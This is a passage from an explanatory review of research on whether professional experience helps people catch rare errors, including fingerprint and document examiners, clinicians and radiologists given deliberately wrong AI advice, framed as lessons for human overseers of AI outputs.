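| 90% | −1.1 | 98% | 54% |
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.25% (1 in 400) | 3.0 | 2% | Almost 0% |

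This screener can tell fakes from genuine documents equally well in every row. But when only one document in 400 is fake, the screener gets the most answers right by letting nearly every fake through. The formula gives equal weight to the harm from a miss and from a false alarm. If a miss did 399 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion in the last row would be 0 again, and the screener would catch 84% of the fakes.

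In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested whether experience protects professionals from the effect. Participants compared 100 faces with photographs on identity documents. Each participant was randomly assigned a version in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents were fake. People misjudged a larger share of whichever type was rare, accepting more of the fakes or rejecting more of the genuine documents.

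Professionals followed the same pattern as everyone else. The first of the three experiments included only 24 of them, spread across nine combinations of fake rate and feedback, so it could probably have detected only a very large difference. The other two included about 270 and 525 professionals, among them bartenders, police officers and security guards. They reported their own occupations to an online survey company, so some may have had less relevant experience than they claimed.

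As fakes became rarer, people in the two larger experiments became less willing to flag a document. Their sensitivity (d') was also lower when 10% of the documents were fake than when half were, so this reluctance may not explain all the extra misses. But some of the fall in d' could be an artefact of the reluctance.

Weatherford and colleagues thought bar door staff might do better, because they probably see more fakes than other security staff, but they did not. In the third experiment, the researchers asked 403 professionals who checked documents at work about their jobs. Years of experience, days of training and time spent checking documents per shift did not significantly predict accuracy.

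However, professionals who used digital aids at work accepted about 12 percentage points more of the fakes. The aids ranged from tools for checking watermarks to software that compares faces with police photographs. People who rely on such tools may get less practice at judging faces. But the researchers did not test the tools, and the jobs that use them may differ in other ways.

Telling people after every decision whether they were right did not reliably help either, and in an earlier study by some of the same researchers it made the effect worse. If people are told that nearly every document was genuine, they learn that fakes are rare and become less suspicious. Even fast, accurate feedback can therefore lead them to catch fewer fakes. An overseer may need practice on a set with many errors, as well as feedback on ordinary work.

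Airport screeners face the same problem when they search X-ray images of bags for weapons. Weatherford and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Wolfe, Brunelli and Horowitz in which newly trained screeners also missed more of the rare targets. In some search tasks, people miss rare objects because they stop looking too soon, and letting them correct hasty decisions can help. Extra time to reconsider has not solved the problem in face matching, where people have usually seen the whole face and judged it wrongly.

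Professionals may do worse at work than in these experiments. They did not seem to bring a habit of expecting documents to be genuine into the test, perhaps because they treated it as separate from their jobs. A test in which half the documents are fake could therefore show that someone can spot fakes, but not how many they catch on an ordinary shift.

### Where professionals do better

Some studies are more favourable to experienced staff. Towler and colleagues tested 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had compared faces for seven years on average, and 42 people recruited online. Weatherford and colleagues cite this study as evidence that professionals outperform novices, by a margin that grew modestly as the tests got harder.

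But Towler and colleagues designed the study to evaluate a half-day course, so the two groups were not closely matched. The staff took the tests at work on their normal wages, while the online participants received two dollars, so the staff may have tried harder. Even a real advantage would not show that staff improve with each year of service, and Towler and colleagues note that earlier studies of people in similar roles had found no such improvement.

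Airport X-ray screening seems easier to learn than face matching. Some cross-sectional studies found better detection among screeners with more experience or more computer-based training. Weatherford and colleagues also report early success for research-based training in airport security, while results for face matching are mixed. A new screener may not recognise a knife pointing towards the camera, but a computer can show them hundreds of such images and give the answer each time. Some airports also insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags.

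Fingerprint examiners have the clearest advantage over novices. *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise* (Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy, 2011) compared 37 qualified examiners with 37 students. Each person judged 36 pairs of prints: 12 from the same finger, 12 from different fingers chosen at random, and 12 from different fingers that a computer had selected because they looked alike.

*Fingerprinting Error Rates Down Under* (2012), a commentary on the study, reports that the examiners recognised 92% of the matching pairs and wrongly declared a match in 0.7% of the lookalikes. The students recognised 75% of the matching pairs but declared a match in 55% of the lookalikes. On those two kinds of pair, d' was about 3.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the students.

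According to the commentary, the students, who took part for course credit, may not have tried very hard. But they correctly rejected 77% of the random pairs, so they were not simply guessing. Poor motivation may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

But more years in the profession do not seem to make fingerprint examiners more accurate. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints, including difficult lookalikes found by searching the FBI's database. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different fingers, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. Length of experience did not correlate significantly with the measures of accuracy the researchers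 could test.

Skilled professions can also contain a few people who make most of the mistakes. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) gave 173 volunteers 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. False matches occurred in fewer than 1% of the relevant comparisons, and a limited number of examiners made most of the errors. An employer could not tell from the profession's average error rate whether a particular examiner was among those few.

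### What professionals know about their own mistakes

In the study by Ulery and colleagues, 85% of the fingerprint examiners wrongly ruled out at least one match. Yet 65% of the examiners said they were not aware of having made that mistake since their training. Those who knew of past mistakes were no more or less likely to make new ones.

How laboratories check examiners' work may explain some of this. Professional guidelines require a second examiner to verify every declared match, but verification is optional when the first examiner rules one out. Examiners are therefore more likely to hear about false matches than about missed ones. Their profession also considers false matches more serious, so they have good reason to be cautious about declaring a match. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner who did not know the first verdict would have caught all the false matches and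 most of the missed ones.

The examiners were better at judging individual cases. Their difficulty ratings were a good guide to whether they had ruled out a match correctly, and they rated only 13 of the 450 matches they missed as very easy or obvious. A laboratory could use such ratings to decide which verdicts to recheck, even if examiners underestimate how often they are wrong overall.

People who compare faces also tend to overestimate their ability. Towler and colleagues report that 93% of the staff who took the half-day course believed it had improved their accuracy, although the tests showed no improvement. People may overestimate themselves partly because they recognise friends and relatives so easily that they do not realise how hard it is to match strangers' faces.

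Aamodt and Custer's 2006 meta-analysis of research on lie detection found that neither experience nor confidence was correlated with accuracy. Lie detection is particularly hard to learn on the job, because an interviewer who believes a liar may never discover the mistake, and confessions come mostly from people the interviewer already suspected.

### When years on the job help

The studies of faces and fingerprints found no reliable link between years of service and accuracy, even among fingerprint examiners, who were far better than novices. People may learn most of the skill during training and their first supervised cases, and then stop improving. Training programmes may also mostly select people who were already good. Comparing staff with different lengths of service cannot distinguish between these explanations.

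Fingerprint examiners have several advantages over passport officers. Fingerprint ridges keep the same pattern for life, although a print from a crime scene may be smudged or distorted. A face changes with age, weight and lighting, so two photographs of one person can look less alike than photographs of two strangers. Fingerprint trainees can practise on prints whose source is known, and later a colleague checks every match they declare. They can also take their time, while a passport officer may have only seconds.

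Novices also have much more practice with faces than with fingerprints. Few students have compared two fingerprints, so even brief training could put a professional well ahead of them. But everyone has spent years looking at faces, and a passport officer who gets no feedback on their mistakes may improve little on the job.

An AI overseer who approves hundreds of outputs a day and rarely hears about mistakes is in much the same position as a passport reviewer. An overseer who spends an hour investigating a suspected failure, and then has a colleague check the conclusion, works more like a facial examiner. An organisation that employed both for ten years would have good reason to expect skill only from the second.

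## Clinicians: years in practice, number of cases, accuracy and confidence

Hospitals and insurers record how doctors treat their patients and which patients survive, so researchers can study far more clinicians than passport officers. Researchers have grouped clinicians by age, years in practice and number of cases. Nearly all of these clinicians worked without AI, so the results are about their skill at the clinical work itself and their confidence in that skill.

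### Years in practice and quality of care

*Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. In 45, longer-serving doctors did worse on at least some measures and no better on the rest. In all twelve evaluations of medical knowledge, younger or more recently trained doctors did better. In one of these, doctors under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited.

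Choudhry and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured too many different things. In one of the studies, of 289 internists (specialists in general adult medicine) certified 5 to 15 years earlier, the correlation between exam score and years since certification was about −0.3. If both follow a normal curve, about 60 of every 100 doctors in the more recently certified half would score above the median, compared with 40 in the other half.

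Another study followed 39,007 heart attack patients and found that deaths rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had left medical school. At that rate, if 10 in 100 of a new graduate's patients died, about 11 in 100 would die under a doctor who graduated twenty years earlier. The margin of error was about as large as the 0.5% estimate.

These gaps may have more to do with when the doctors trained, which researchers call a cohort effect, than with their years of practice. Many of the evaluations checked whether doctors followed current guidelines, and a doctor who trained before a guideline existed might ignore it out of habit but still recognise a disease as well as ever. Choudhry and colleagues suggested that the gap could shrink as doctors trained under newer methods grew older. Diagnosis is the part of a doctor's work most like an overseer's, but they noted that nobody had rigorously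 tested whether long-serving doctors were better at it.

*Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers the research published since then, and the balance of results is very different.

| Link between experience and quality | Studies up to June 2004 | Studies from June 2004 to November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or partly positive | 2 of 62 (3%) | 27 of 63 (43%) |
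| None | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Quality rose, then fell | 2 (3%) | No separate count |
| Negative or partly negative | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |

The newer review found no clear overall link between experience and quality. The pattern should not have changed this much if years of practice simply wore down doctors' skills. Some of the change may have come from the retirement of doctors who trained under the oldest rules. Some may also have come from the kinds of work researchers chose to study, because the newer review found the clearest benefits of experience in safety, particularly in surgery. Both reviews count results without weighting them by study size, so a study of 20 doctors counts as much as a study of thousands.

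Doctors' scores on knowledge tests do seem to be related to how they practise. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists, in which patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were less likely to receive tests and treatments of little value.

### Age, caseload and deaths in hospital

Comparisons of older and younger doctors can mislead if sicker patients seek out the older ones. To avoid this problem, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists, doctors who treat only patients admitted to hospital. Hospitalists usually work fixed shifts, so the one a patient gets depends largely on when the patient arrives.

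Patients of older doctors were more likely to die within 30 days, in a comparison of doctors within the same hospital that adjusted for differences between patients. The patients' death rate was 10.8% if their doctor was under 40, 11.1% if the doctor was in their forties, 11.3% if in their fifties and 12.1% if aged 60 or over. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups amounts to one extra death for every 77 patients, and most of it is between doctors in their fifties and those aged 60 or over.

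The gap depended heavily on how many patients a doctor treated. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each extra ten years of the doctor's age raised patients' odds of death by 19%, or nearly two more deaths per 100 patients at the average death rate. Among those with 91 to 200 admissions, the increase was 6%, or a little over half a death per 100. Among those with more than 200, the doctor's age made no detectable difference.

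Regular practice may therefore keep a doctor's skills from fading. But Tsugawa and colleagues point out that declining skills could instead lead to lighter caseloads, if doctors choose to see fewer patients or their colleagues encourage them to. A hospital therefore could not assume that doubling a struggling 65-year-old doctor's caseload would help.

A cohort effect is also plausible. Hospital medicine became a speciality only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors probably began in general practice, while the younger ones trained for shift work, handovers and teamwork on hospital wards. If that explains the gap, today's young hospitalists may keep their advantage as they age. The study compared different doctors over four years, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right.

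*Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a meta-analysis, found that death rates were about 14% higher among patients of the oldest surgeons than among patients of middle-aged surgeons, and only about 2% higher among patients of the youngest. However, *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026), a review of 17 studies covering more than seven million patients, found that older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality. On medical wards, though, the limited evidence favoured younger doctors.

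The two reviews of surgeons disagree partly because studies define "older" differently. In the studies that Heybati and colleagues collected, the threshold for an older surgeon ranged from 45 to 65, so a 50-year-old surgeon counted as older in some studies and younger in others. If skill rises until middle age and then declines, moving the threshold could reverse the result.

### Experience in judging minds

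Death rates depend on many things besides a doctor's judgment, such as nursing and how quickly treatment starts. Research in mental health measures judgment more directly. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians' accuracy at tasks such as diagnosing patients or predicting how they would fare.

Clinicians with more education or experience were slightly more accurate (d = 0.12). The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. It is different from d', which measures discrimination.

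If clinicians get half of their judgments right overall, a d of 0.12 means the more experienced ones get about 53 of every 100 right and the less experienced ones about 47. Spengler and colleagues describe the benefit as almost a 13% increase in accuracy. That sounds larger, probably because it is the relative increase from 47 to 53. Studies from 1997 to 2010, with a further 6,685 clinicians, gave a similar d of 0.16, or about 54 correct judgments against 46.

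Many of these studies covered only a limited range of experience. One study compared people with no clinical experience to people with a great deal of it and found an effect size (d) of 1.71, or roughly 82 correct judgments by the experienced group for every 18 by the inexperienced group. Clinicians may therefore gain most of their skill early, as fingerprint examiners seem to do.

Experience can change how psychologists work without making them more accurate. Wilcox, Schroeder and Drefs (2023), in *Clinical Reasoning*, describe two studies of psychologists who assess children's learning difficulties. Experienced and less experienced psychologists looked at similar information and came to similar conclusions. In other research, experienced practitioners reached an accurate diagnosis faster than students did and considered fewer possible explanations. Practitioners often make more mistakes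 than students when giving standard psychological tests.

Most of this evidence compares different people, but the 2016 study by Goldberg and colleagues followed the same therapists over time. On average, their clients' results became very slightly worse as the therapists spent more time in practice and saw more cases. The decline was too small to matter much to any one client, and some therapists improved. But fewer clients dropped out early as their therapists gained experience.

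### How closely confidence follows accuracy

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians judged mental health or psychological issues and rated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15. If half of all judgments are right and clinicians feel confident about half of them, a correlation of 0.15 means that 57 or 58 of every 100 confident judgments are right, compared with 42 or 43 of every 100 unconfident ones.

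Miller and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence is a better guide to their accuracy than earlier scholars had assumed. The true correlation between the two may be somewhat higher than their estimate, since journals seem to have favoured small studies with weak or negative results. But a supervisor who rechecked only the less confident half of clinicians' judgments would still miss more than 40% of the mistakes. The correlation also does not show whether clinicians are too confident overall.

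Clinicians' confidence was least closely related to their accuracy when they made repeated judgments, and more closely related when the condition they were looking for was common. Someone who checks hundreds of AI outputs a day makes repeated judgments and is looking for errors that are rare, so their confidence may be a poor guide to their accuracy.

More years in practice do not always make clinicians more confident. In *Perception of Suicide Risk in Mental Health Professionals*, Gale, Hawley and colleagues (2016) showed 400 psychiatrists, nurses and social workers a short description of a patient. They told participants that the patient was one of twenty, ten of whom had died by suicide, and asked whether this patient was one of the ten. The patient was invented, and the researchers had left out strong warning signs such as earlier suicide attempts, so participants had little reason to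 think they were much more than 50% likely to be right.

Even so, 46% of the staff said they were at least 80% likely to be right, including 54% of the nurses and 38% of the doctors. Their length of service, about 14 years on average, was not significantly related to their answer or their confidence. This counts against the idea that confidence must keep growing when feedback is poor, although the study used only one invented case and did not follow anyone over time.

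Clinicians may also fail to notice when a case is too hard for them. In a 2013 experiment, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American physicians four written cases, two fairly easy and two hard. The physicians got 55% of their diagnoses right on the easy cases and only 6% on the hard ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 10. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, they overestimated their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the easy cases and 58 on the hard ones. The more confident physicians were, the fewer extra tests they requested, so misplaced confidence could stop them from discovering a mistake.

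Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of the problem in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. They showed 71 dentists and 181 students seven cases, each with a photograph and five possible diagnoses.

| Condition | Average confidence, 1 to 10 | Correct diagnoses per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hairy tongue, which is harmless | 7.2 | 70 |
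| Pyogenic granuloma, a benign growth | 7.0 | 63 |
| Lichen planus, an inflammation | 6.9 | 55 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer | 6.7 | 63 |
| Leukoplakia, a patch that can become cancerous | 6.6 | 60 |
| Facial nerve palsy | 6.3 | 35 |
| Herpes zoster, or shingles | 6.1 | 54 |

Participants were half as accurate on facial palsy as on hairy tongue, but their average confidence was less than one point lower. Some recognised the palsy but chose the wrong side of the face, and they could easily have felt they had answered correctly.

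Within each case, each extra point of confidence still multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.27, enough to raise accuracy from 57% to 63%. But the confidence ratings were a poor guide to whether a whole type of case was too hard. The tables combine dentists with students, so it is unclear from them whether the qualified dentists' confidence was better justified.

### Where learning is visible: mammography

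Radiologists get better at reading screening mammograms on the job. Researchers compared the results of 231 American radiologists at different stages of their careers, using 1.6 million screening mammograms read at 280 clinics and hospitals between 1996 and 2005. Among radiologists who had not completed a fellowship (extra specialist training) in breast imaging, the odds of a false alarm fell by 11% to 15% a year during the first three years of practice, with no sign that they missed more cancers as a result.

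In their first year, these radiologists found cancer in about 3 of every 100 women they called back for further tests. The number rose to about 4 by the third year and 5 by the twentieth.

These radiologists became better at discriminating cancer from healthy cases, whereas the invented reviewer had only changed criterion. Suppose a new radiologist catches 85% of cancers and raises false alarms for 12% of healthy women. If the odds of a false alarm fall by 13% a year for three years and the catch rate stays the same, the false-alarm rate drops to about 8% and d' rises from 2.2 to 2.4.

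Radiologists with a fellowship had no such learning curve, because they already met the desired standards in their first year. Specialist training seems to have given them what others took years to learn, although stronger candidates may also be more likely to win fellowships.

The number of mammograms a radiologist reads has a similar effect. Diana Buist led a study that compared 120 radiologists' caseloads in one year with their results in the next, using about 784,000 screening mammograms. The radiologists caught 85% of cancers on average, and this did not differ significantly with caseload. Their average false-alarm rate was 9.1%, and those with the smallest caseloads had higher rates.

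The mix of cases mattered too. Radiologists who read mostly screening mammograms and few diagnostic ones, which are for women who already have a symptom or a suspicious scan, raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer cancers. This looks more like a stricter criterion for flagging a scan than greater skill. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, where Buist worked, notes that Europe and Canada require five to ten times as many readings as the United States. Their screening programmes have fewer false alarms and find a similar share of cancers, but they may differ from American programmes in other ways.

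*Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004), however, covers 124 radiologists and 469,512 mammograms and finds no sign that experience or volume improves overall performance. It suggests that they may only change how readily a radiologist calls a mammogram suspicious. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, the share of cancers caught ranged from 63% to 97% among both routine and occasional readers, so some occasional readers caught a much larger share than some routine readers did.

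Newer research on breast MRI supports the view that radiologists mainly learn to avoid false alarms. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, readers worked through a set of training scans, and the share of cancers they caught stayed roughly the same throughout. Readers who had taken an earlier course got better at recognizing when a woman did not have cancer until about the 75th scan, while those who had not taken it were still improving at the end of the set.

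### Why radiologists get better feedback than therapists

Biopsies reveal far more false alarms than missed cancers, which may explain why radiologists learn to avoid false alarms sooner than they learn to catch more cancers. About 5 of every 1,000 women in the 2004 study had cancer. At the average rates in Buist's study, a radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms will find four or five cancers, miss fewer than one and recall about 90 healthy women. The radiologist therefore has about a hundred false alarms to learn from for every miss.

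Therapists have no test like a biopsy to check their judgments against. A client who stops coming may have recovered, lost hope or moved away, and one who improves might have improved without treatment. Wilcox and colleagues note that medicine can count deaths and days in hospital, while psychology has few such objective measures of error. Therapists can see whether clients keep coming, and client retention did improve among the therapists Goldberg and colleagues followed. In both professions, people seem to have got better at avoiding the failures they could see.

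Radiologists can get better feedback by asking colleagues for a second opinion or following up their own suspicious findings with a biopsy, as the researcher Diana Miglioretti recommends in AuntMinnie's *Defining mammography skill depends on how it's measured*. Of the two, only the second opinion can reveal a cancer that the radiologist never suspected.

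## Experiments: does professional experience protect against wrong AI advice

Researchers have also tested clinicians who work with AI advice, and in several experiments they deliberately made some of the advice wrong. These seeded errors let them check whether experienced clinicians catch more of the AI's mistakes than beginners do.

### The Cologne mammogram experiment

In a widely cited study from Cologne, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

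| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Minimum d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The d' values are rough calculations from the other two columns. A radiologist who gives a wrong rating after a correct suggestion has rejected good advice, which counts as a false alarm. A correct rating after a wrong suggestion counts as a caught error. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion but chosen a different wrong rating, so the true catch rates and d' could be higher.

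The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as the inexperienced ones, while all three groups rejected good advice about equally often, in 18% to 20% of cases. The very experienced radiologists were therefore better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. They still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

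A hospital might never notice that very experienced radiologists do better when the AI is wrong. If the AI were wrong in only one case in a hundred, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of 79% for inexperienced radiologists and 82% for very experienced ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI. They also made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a tool that failed so often. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without one.

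### Reading the same mammograms with and without AI

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a 2026 study that did include unaided reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms first unaided, then with AI ratings, and then with both AI ratings and heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

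When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 cases (36%). The least experienced pair did so in 25 of 60 cases (42%) and the most experienced pair in 18 of 60 (30%). That gap could easily be due to chance or to one unusually careful senior radiologist.

The radiologists did not benefit much from making their own reading first. They gave up a correct first reading for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). The most experienced pair did so in 28% of cases and the least experienced pair in 38%.

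The heatmaps made a bigger difference than experience. They cut the share of wrong ratings that radiologists followed from 36% to 18%. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed 20% of the wrong ratings, fewer than the most experienced pair had followed without them. The most experienced pair still made a biased decision in about one in six cases. However, the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

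Other explanations have been less useful. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes an experiment that compared "local" explanations, which point to part of the image, with "global" ones, which show typical examples of the diagnosis. Compared with global explanations, local ones made physicians more likely to follow correct advice (93% accuracy versus 85%) but no better at spotting wrong advice (24% versus 26%).

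Students also seem easier to mislead than qualified staff. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

### Why misses are harder to catch than false alarms

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each area from 0 to 100.

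The tool missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the tool but 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on these images, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it.

In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib explains that readers searched less when the tool had not marked the right area. But their gaze changed by only about 6%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop alone. Readers may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

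The tool had also marked something on 14 other mammograms, all from women without cancer. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of these women unaided and 39% with the tool. Readers therefore flagged fewer mammograms in both groups when they used the tool, which suggests that part of its effect was to make them require stronger evidence before flagging one.

A low-scoring mark may even reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which the tool marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the tool.

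Taib and colleagues found that 14 years of experience did not prevent a large fall in the catch rate, but they tested no novices, so their study cannot show whether experience helped. The readers knew mammography well but, according to Hall, had used AI tools very little.

Experienced readers handled the AI's false alarms much better than less experienced ones in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a slight widening where an artery branches off.

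Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated these harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, and with AI in only 7. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. The very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience had given them no advantage on these scans without AI, but it seems to have protected them from the AI's false alarms.

Similarly, the inexperienced radiologists in the Cologne experiment were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high.

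Experience may therefore protect overseers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. An overseer checking a false alarm knows where to look, and an expert can examine that spot and recognise a harmless feature. To catch a miss, the overseer has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI. Radiologists also get much more feedback on false alarms than on misses in their ordinary work. But these studies are small and cover different tasks, so a better test would give novices and experts both kinds of error in the same experiment.

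### Doctors who consult language models

Language models can give doctors a diagnosis with fluent reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

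The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those who received error-free advice.

The average probably understates the harm in the three altered cases. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the doctors given flawed advice were right in only about 62% of the altered ones. The trial shows that qualified doctors can follow a wrong diagnosis even when they are free to ignore the AI, but it was not designed to compare senior doctors with junior ones.

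Doctors may also judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents, doctors training as specialists, with wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had rated the image correctly, they changed the patient's care plan to match the wrong estimate. They rated the image incorrectly but chose the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

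These residents judged the images correctly but did not overrule the AI when it was wrong, so a test of image rating alone would have overestimated their ability to oversee it. More senior doctors may find overruling the AI easier because they are used to making the final decision, but a study of residents cannot show whether they do.

### Which radiologists gain from AI

An overseer also needs to accept good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without predictions from a real AI, which gave a probability for each disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

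The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them. Confident predictions that a disease was absent helped, but uncertain predictions hurt. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that a disease was absent. These effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine the two sources of evidence with a formula:

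log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has weights b and d both equal to 1 (this d is unrelated to d'). If b is below 1, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight. Because the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, the AI's evidence should include only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. Radiologists in the study gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own.

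Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, would multiply those odds by four if it were independent evidence. It adds nothing new, so the radiologist should stay at 80%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. One who makes the same mistake but gives the prediction only half its weight multiplies the odds by two and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. A radiologist can therefore give an AI's prediction too little weight and still become too confident because of it.

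This finding is consistent with the Cologne experiment, in which radiologists followed the AI too readily. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the advice was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to AI advice in general. People who cannot tell good advice from bad will follow too much bad advice and also reject too much good advice.

Years of experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), which covered 140 of the radiologists and 15 diagnoses. Some radiologists became more accurate with AI and others less. Those with more than six years of experience benefited no more or less than the rest, and neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before made a detectable difference.

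Radiologists' skill without AI did not predict who would gain from it either, but those who were most accurate without AI generally remained the most accurate with it. A hospital could therefore use a test of task skill to choose the best radiologists. To find out whether the AI helps a particular radiologist, the hospital would have to test that person with and without it.

The reanalysis also shows that using the same cases to measure both starting skill and improvement makes weak readers appear to gain most, even if the AI helps everyone equally. This is because a radiologist who happens to misread a case unaided will probably do better on it the next time, with or without AI. Weak readers did appear to gain most in these data, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers measured starting skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

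The reanalysis used data from the same experiment, so it is not an independent result. Later research has found more of a link with experience. In a 2026 study led by Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich, twelve doctors described brain MRI scans in writing and suggested diagnoses, which they could revise after seeing what GPT-4.1 suggested from their descriptions. AuntMinnieEurope reports that four were specialists in brain imaging, four were radiology residents and four were residents in neurology or neurosurgery.

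According to AuntMinnie, more experienced readers gained less from the model's suggestions, but the model was more accurate when it worked from their descriptions. Experience can therefore improve the advice when the AI relies on what a person tells it. The chest X-ray AI worked directly from the image, so radiologists could not improve its predictions this way.

Experienced doctors sometimes gain a great deal from AI too. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung. It also cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. Experienced doctors may gain more when the AI is good at something they find hard.

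### Optometrists who were surer but no more accurate

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy and confidence of 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Half had more experience in the retinal disease clinic than the rest. Each optometrist diagnosed 30 cases from retinal scans: ten without AI, ten with the AI's suggested diagnoses, and ten with both the suggestions and a coloured overlay marking features in the scan. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong or undecided.

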